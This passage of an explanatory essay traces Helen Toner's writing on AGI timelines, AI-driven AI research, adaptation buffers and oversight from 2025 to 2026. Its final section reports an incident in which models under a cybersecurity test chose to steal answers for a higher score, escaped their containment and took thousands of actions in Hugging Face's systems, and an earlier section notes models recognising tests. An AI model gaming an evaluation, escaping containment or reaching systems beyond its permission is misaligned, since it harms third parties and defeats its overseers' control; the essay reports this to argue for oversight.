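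The comment is fair to the evidence, since company leaders, AI researchers and the users of a forecasting site all follow AI closely. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* contains a harsher version, in which believers in near-term AGI are a niche subculture of people "just saying increasingly small numbers to each other". If forecasters mostly copy one another, fifty short forecasts provide little more evidence than one. This is a real danger on Metaculus, where everyone can see the community's estimate. But copying poorly explains the views of Erdil, who argues against the short forecasts from economic data, or of LeCun, who has spent years telling the industry that it is on the wrong path. Physicists who laugh at the idea of near-term AGI are also making a forecast, and they have no better record at predicting AI.

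The reader who cited the AAAI survey also thought that the burden of proof still lay with people who predict fast progress. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, answers this from the standpoint of someone who distrusts speculation. He grants that Cotra's 2020 median forecast of about 2052 rested on a debatable comparison between computers and brains, but more direct evidence has appeared since then. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert, and by May 2026 that length was doubling every three months. Customer spending on AI was also growing rapidly. Schubert concludes that anyone who predicts very long timelines now has to explain why this growth should slow dramatically.

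Yarrow Bouchard replied that fast revenue growth is equally compatible with an investment bubble, or with products that are useful but narrow. Bouchard also cited critics who consider METR's measurements too flawed to support any conclusion, and called extrapolation without a causal explanation "mysticism". Other commenters answered that separate groups had found similar growth with different tasks, and that Anthropic had tripled its revenue in a single quarter. Bouchard is right that a curve does not explain itself. But a causal account did exist. In March 2025 Todd had argued that progress had four drivers, and that all of them would keep working through 2028:

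- training on more data with more computing power;
- reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts;
- giving a model more computation while it works on an answer;
- software that lets a model act as an agent.

By October 2026 all four were still working, and the progress he had projected from them had turned out too slow.

The burden of proof also depends on what people are being asked to accept. Anyone who wants others to believe that AGI will arrive by 2030 needs strong evidence. Toner was asking for preparation, and by the arithmetic above, a 10% chance can be enough to justify that. A sceptic who rejects her request has to show that the chance is tiny or that the preparation would not help. It is not enough to point out that the short forecasts are unproven.

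A sceptic can, however, accept the dates and still see no hurry. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, cites Toner's essay and agrees that even people fairly relaxed about existential risk now often have timelines of five or ten years. She suspects that many of them expect AI to then take a very long time to transform the physical world. Economists in a Forecasting Research Institute survey that Schubert discusses had similar expectations. Asked to assume that by 2030 AI would outperform top humans in research, coding and leadership and handle nearly all physical tasks, they still projected growth of just 3.5% a year by 2050. Schubert doubts that they had fully taken in the scenario. Even if they had, slow growth offers limited reassurance about the dangers Toner wanted to prepare for, since a company can lose control of a capable system, or a thief can steal it, long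 before it affects growth figures.

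## From arrival dates to the causes of disagreement, April 2025 to December 2026

In May 2025, the month after her essay on long timelines appeared, Toner gave a talk, *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (2025), which she also published in her newsletter that June. She declined to discuss AGI timelines or "P(doom)", the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe, because she thought arguments about them were less productive. News about AI was contradictory. In April 2025 alone, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton had argued that AI was a normal technology that would spread as earlier ones had, while "AI 2027", a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, described AGI by 2027 and a radically transformed world soon after. Toner thought both views had some truth in them. She split the disagreement into three technical questions: how far current methods can go, how much AI can improve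 AI, and whether AI will remain a tool.

### How far can current methods go?

Toner thought it was misguided to ask, as people often do, whether developers can reach AGI just by making language models larger. Her reason was that companies had not only enlarged the first GPT model of 2018 but also changed its architecture and data, and added reasoning and the ability to act as an agent. She pictured possible technologies as a tree and asked whether the field was on a good branch or would have to go back and try another.

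In favour of the current approach, she pointed out that 10 to 15 years of progress had come from small and medium-sized improvements. She considered even the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, a big improvement on older networks rather than a new paradigm. Researchers inside the companies believed they could still scale up several things, such as reasoning training and learning from images. Widely used products would also supply training data for the next models.

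As counterevidence, she listed problems that had lasted through several generations of models. The models made up facts, seldom said "I don't know" when they should have, and could do something impressive once without doing it reliably. They learned from one huge training run and from whatever a user showed them in a session, but had no good way to get better at a job over six months, as an employee does. The gains from pre-training, the initial phase of learning to imitate text, also seemed to be slowing, just as further scaling began to cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

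A forecaster who thinks current AI methods can lead to AGI can extrapolate existing trends, and will usually get an early date. Anyone who thinks those methods are a dead end has to add the time needed to invent a replacement, which existing trends don't show. Toner illustrated this with METR's chart of how long a task AI can complete, a length that was then doubling every seven months. Some people extended the curve and predicted AI that could do a month's work by 2030. Others objected that the chart required only a 50% success rate and covered only isolated software and reasoning problems.

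A few weeks earlier, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner had examined one of the new things to scale, the training of reasoning models. A developer gives a language model problems to solve, strengthens the chains of thought that lead to correct answers and weakens the others. The model gets only as many attempts as the company can pay people to grade, unless software can check the answers, in which case the main limit is computing power. Developers concentrated on coding and mathematics because software can test whether a program works and validate a formal proof.

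A definite answer is not always easy to check. Finding out whether a reaction will produce a certain chemical, for example, takes a laboratory. A poem written to fit set constraints has no single correct version, but it is easy to check that it fits them.

She therefore asked where else developers could grade answers automatically, and how far skill in those areas would spill over into others. For rapid progress to continue, wider grading, spillover, or both had to work quite well. Developers could ask a language model to do the grading, which works for almost any subject but may reward the wrong thing. Researchers had found that adding computer code to a model's early training improved its logic on problems unrelated to code, but nobody could predict how far such spillover would go.

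Toner guessed that automatic grading would reach only a small proportion of what people want AI to do, but would still produce enough general ability for small, hand-made datasets to cover much of the rest. She did not know whether one dataset would be enough for "be a personal assistant", or whether booking a flight and scheduling a meeting would each need their own. A company could cover most office work quickly with broad datasets, but narrow ones would take much longer because it would have to go through the economy task by task.

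### How much can AI improve AI?

In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Toner cited some early signs of such a feedback loop. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve algorithms, had sped up the training of a Gemini model by 1%. Cotra had informally asked machine-learning researchers and engineers how much AI tools helped them, and found productivity gains of 10–150% for junior staff and 2–30% for senior staff. The lead engineer of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, said Claude had written around 80% of the tool's code.

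The last figure is compatible with a modest gain in productivity, although it sounds the most dramatic. The tools made mistakes, so people still had to read and test the code. Toner thought research judgement could become the next bottleneck, followed by real-world experiments or deployments, but she was not certain that any of these would resist automation.

If AI can take over every step of AI research, progress will speed up, and extrapolating today's trend gives a date that is too late. But if even one step still needs people, AI will advance only as fast as they can do that step, and a forecaster who counted on explosive progress will be wrong by years or decades.

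### Will AI remain a tool?

Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should control, and LeCun has said that future systems will stay under control because people set their objectives. Toner urged those who disagree to take this view seriously. Nearly all AI systems in 2025 worked as tools under people's control, as when a user opened ChatGPT, asked a question and closed it. If that continues, the main concern is who uses AI and for what, a problem societies have faced with many earlier technologies.

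She also gave reasons to doubt it. Developers "grow" a model by letting an optimisation process adjust billions of numbers, rather than assembling it from components they understand, as engineers do with a phone. They then test the model to find out what it does, but some models had begun to remark that a situation looked like a test, and a test is of little use if recognising it changes the model's behaviour. Companies could also make a lot of money from systems that carry out long, complicated assignments with little supervision. Toner suggested that such a system might come to resemble a market or a bureaucracy, which keeps optimising for something after any one person stops paying attention, even though it has no mind of its own.

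This question hardly affects a forecast of when AI will answer questions as well as an expert. It matters more for milestones that require independent work, such as replacing a remote employee. If people have to approve every step, those milestones will come later, or never, however capable the model is. They will come sooner if a system can work without approval, around the clock and at its own speed.

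### Uneven progress

In October 2025 Toner gave a talk at a conference in Berkeley, where much of the audience expected very powerful AI soon. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* takes its title from a word Ethan Mollick and colleagues used for AI's uneven abilities. The best models of 2024 could answer about half the questions on a PhD-level science test but struggled to determine whether two lines crossed once or twice. When a Claude model running a small shop in Anthropic's office was offered $100 for a $15 set of drinks, it replied that it would consider the offer.

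Such examples do little to show that unevenness will last, because they go out of date quickly, and the models that could not count crossings were already a year old. Toner's better argument was about the causes of unevenness. Training works best where success is easy to measure, and nobody knows for years whether a business strategy was good. A programmer can paste an entire codebase into a model, but Toner's colleague who manages CSET's finances depends on awkward university portals, outdated guidance and knowing whom to call. Armies, unlike scientists, have enemies who will try to trick their AI. Some work is also physical or goes better in person.

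The most serious objection is that AI will learn to do AI research and then repair its own weaknesses. Toner thought people who expected this might be right. She also stressed that jagged progress could still be very disruptive in the short run, and that AI might eventually surpass people at most or all things. But she rejected considering only that outcome and ignoring the order in which abilities arrive. Safety researchers can wait for better AI to help them if progress is smooth, but if it is jagged, they have to push now to make AI good at safety research and at defence against cyberattacks and disease, because these may otherwise be among the last things it learns.

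If AI stays jagged, it has no single arrival date. Toner said she had long found talk of timelines unhelpful, because people use such different definitions, and preferred to ask "how crazy are things going to get, how soon?" Her question avoids an unproductive argument about thresholds, but it makes forecasters harder to hold to account, because "crazy" needs a definition at least as much as "AGI" does. METR, by contrast, can measure whether AI completes a 27-hour task. The underlying disagreement continued into mid-2026, when 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* listed the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

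### Adaptation buffers

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, published in April 2025, set out a policy for dealing with one danger of rapid progress, which is that AI could help terrorists attack power grids or make biological weapons. She agreed that the danger was real and that society was not ready for it, but disagreed that the only solution was to keep capable models out of most hands indefinitely. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had recently proposed to do this by tracking advanced chips, securing the numerical weights that make up a model, and building safeguards into the models themselves.

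Her objection is that a ban would become both more invasive and less effective over time. Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but matching any given level of ability gets rapidly cheaper. What requires a world-class computing cluster can often be done just a couple of years later on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip. She asked readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

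The delay before an ability spreads is still useful. Toner called it an adaptation buffer, a period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and help power and water companies improve their security. Developers can extend the buffer by delaying open release of a dangerous ability, and researchers can start it earlier by forecasting the ability sooner. She thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun.

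A buffer helps only if it is longer than the time people take to start and finish the work. Suppose it lasts 24 months and overhauling power grid security takes 18. If the government argues for nine months before it begins, the work will finish three months late. A buffer can also end without warning, since someone may find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner wrote that if AI advanced very quickly and several threats came at once, "I don't particularly like our chances". She still thought using the buffers was a better plan than indefinite restriction.

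She limited the argument to misuse. Societies have often adapted to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but they have no experience with machines smarter than people, and she was much less hopeful that they could adapt to those. She was also more open to controls aimed at the most advanced systems. Trying to stop people from putting eight chips in a basement is hopeless, but export controls can reduce the number of organisations able to build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips.

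### The House testimony and the end of 2025

On 7 May 2025 Toner testified about trade secrets and AI to a House subcommittee. The chairman, Darrell Issa, said in his opening statement that Congress could not require companies to disclose trade secrets "under the guise of transparency" (House Judiciary Committee, *Protecting Our Edge*, 2025). Toner said in her written statement (CSET, *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*) that the government had two critical interests, protecting the secrets of leading AI companies and monitoring what they were building, and that it could pursue both.

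She also gave the subcommittee a shorter timeline than the Senate had heard eight months earlier. As in 2024, she was reporting other people's forecasts. The heads of the leading companies said they would probably reach AGI within two to five years, and she said top researchers inside and outside the companies agreed. She argued that AGI would reshape the economy and the international order even if those dates were too optimistic.

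Her two interests fit well with the idea of a buffer, though she did not draw this connection in her opening remarks. Better protection against theft delays the spread of a dangerous ability, and monitoring gives the government earlier notice of it. In April 2026 she made a similar case to the Senate Judiciary Committee at a hearing on Chinese theft of American technology. CSET reported that she told Hawley that American companies should stay ahead, but that this would be worth nothing if AI ended up "overrunning the entire planet".

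OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after a great deal of hype, and it disappointed many users. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". That December, a journalist interviewed 20 people in AI safety and governance for MIT Technology Review. Most said their timelines had lengthened a little over the past year, according to *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the journalist's excerpt from the article in Obsolete.

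Toner was more struck by how much forecasts had shortened since ChatGPT. The journalist paraphrased her as saying that people had long expected AGI to take many decades and now mostly expected it within a few years to 20. She added that if AGI were possible at any time in even the next 30 years, "It's a huge fucking deal" and a lot of people should be working on it. Moving a forecast from 2028 to 2031 does not affect that claim.

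### What the CSET workshop agreed on

In July 2025, CSET held a closed workshop on how much AI can improve AI, with AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts from companies, government, universities and nonprofits. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), came out in January 2026. The participants agreed that leading companies were already using their best models for research, often before releasing them. One accomplished researcher said that on well-chosen tasks AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Participants also broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that governments should start preparing, although estimates of its likelihood varied widely.

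They disagreed about whether automation would make progress accelerate or level off. Toner and colleagues traced the disagreement to different pictures of how research works. In one, AI does a growing share of the work, each improvement speeds up the next, and a 20% gain in productivity becomes tenfold and eventually a thousandfold. In another, AI also does a growing share of the work, but each advance takes so much extra effort that progress levels off. In a third, people keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make.

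Others relied on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about bottlenecks. If AI does a share *f* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research becomes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. It goes twice as fast when half the work is automated, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Nearly all the possible acceleration therefore depends on the last few per cent of the work, which are the tasks nobody has yet seen AI do.

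New data may therefore fail to settle the argument, since each side can explain away what the other regards as evidence. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, one side blamed limited intelligence, and the other blamed a fault in the surrounding software that someone would soon fix. When AI took over more tasks, one side expected this to speed up the automation of the rest, while the other replied that those tasks had been unusually easy to define and check.

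Participants also disagreed about what would follow if AI automated its own development. Some thought it obvious that such a system would be good at many other things. Others thought it would need large amounts of new data for each field, and that in much of science even the best experts have to run one experiment before they can design the next. If the second group is right, governments could have some time to respond between the automation of AI companies and large effects elsewhere.

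The participants still wanted better evidence, and the report proposes three kinds:

| Kind of indicator | Examples | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| General abilities | Completing long tasks; handling messy ones; learning new skills on the job | Hard to define, and only indirectly about AI research |
| Tests of research skill | Engineering; running experiments; proposing ideas; setting a research strategy | Unlike real working conditions, and costly to build for the higher skills |
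| Signs inside companies | Size of the tasks staff delegate to AI; pace of improvement in training methods; researchers' impressions; gap between internal and released models | Often secret, and likely to appear late |

Toner and colleagues knew of no tests for proposing ideas or setting strategy, the skills most relevant to full automation. They did not settle on strong policy recommendations. They noted that new laws in the European Union and California did little to reveal these indicators, and they discussed voluntary or compulsory disclosure and whistleblower protection, both of which Toner had discussed in her 2024 testimony. Some participants with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information informally. Toner and colleagues cautioned that a strict legal duty to disclose could make companies more guarded, for example by giving their lawyers more say over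 what they share.

### The evidence of November 2026

One of these indicators, the length of task AI can complete half the time, has since grown considerably. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and at the seven-month doubling time Toner cited that May, it would have reached roughly seven hours by November 2026. Instead, public models were managing up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks. If the faster pace continued, they would reach a full working month of about 170 hours around September 2027, instead of by 2030.

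These are still mostly software tasks with checkable answers, and half the attempts at the limit still fail. Someone who expects a plateau could say that AI is advancing quickly towards its next obstacle. METR's finding that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score counts more against that view, which predicts slow progress on them. Measurement is a problem whichever view is right, because an indicator is most useful shortly before research becomes fully automated, and by then evaluators may have run out of tasks that are long and hard enough.

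Forecasts lengthened slightly in late 2025, but the November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", shows that this did not last. Someone could accept their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and still expect most other occupations to change much later, if research skills transfer poorly to other fields.

### Oversight inside AI companies

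Automated research would take place largely out of public view. Toner wrote about this in a July 2026 Fortune article, *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By her account, OpenAI's researchers had given the models difficult cybersecurity problems to test their abilities. The models concluded that stealing the answers was the best way to get a high score, escaped from the closed environment meant to contain them, and took thousands of actions inside Hugging Face's systems over several days. Nobody had told them to attack anyone, which makes it hard to regard them simply as tools.

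Toner wrote that the public knew about the attack only because both companies chose to reveal it. The White House had begun, in practice, to require safety tests before companies released their most advanced models, but this didn't cover internal deployment. In 2024 she had wanted companies to disclose such deployment. As a first step, she suggested regularly running the same tests on the best models inside each company, perhaps every quarter. Later, the government could borrow from the rules for other industries. For example, bank regulators place resident examiners in the offices of major banks, and laboratories have to meet stricter standards for more dangerous biological materials.

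None of this requires a forecast of AGI, and Toner did not give one. But the pace of progress affects whether quarterly tests are frequent enough. At METR's rate, the length of task a model can handle grows by nearly 80% in three months, so a company could be using a considerably more capable system before the next test. Testing also carries risk. The models attacked Hugging Face during one test, so more frequent testing would make secure containment more important.

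Inspection inside companies would also make adaptation buffers more useful. The CSET workshop's participants had warned that automated research could widen the gap between the models companies use internally and those available to the public. A wider gap gives society longer to prepare, but only if someone outside the company knows what the unreleased models can do.
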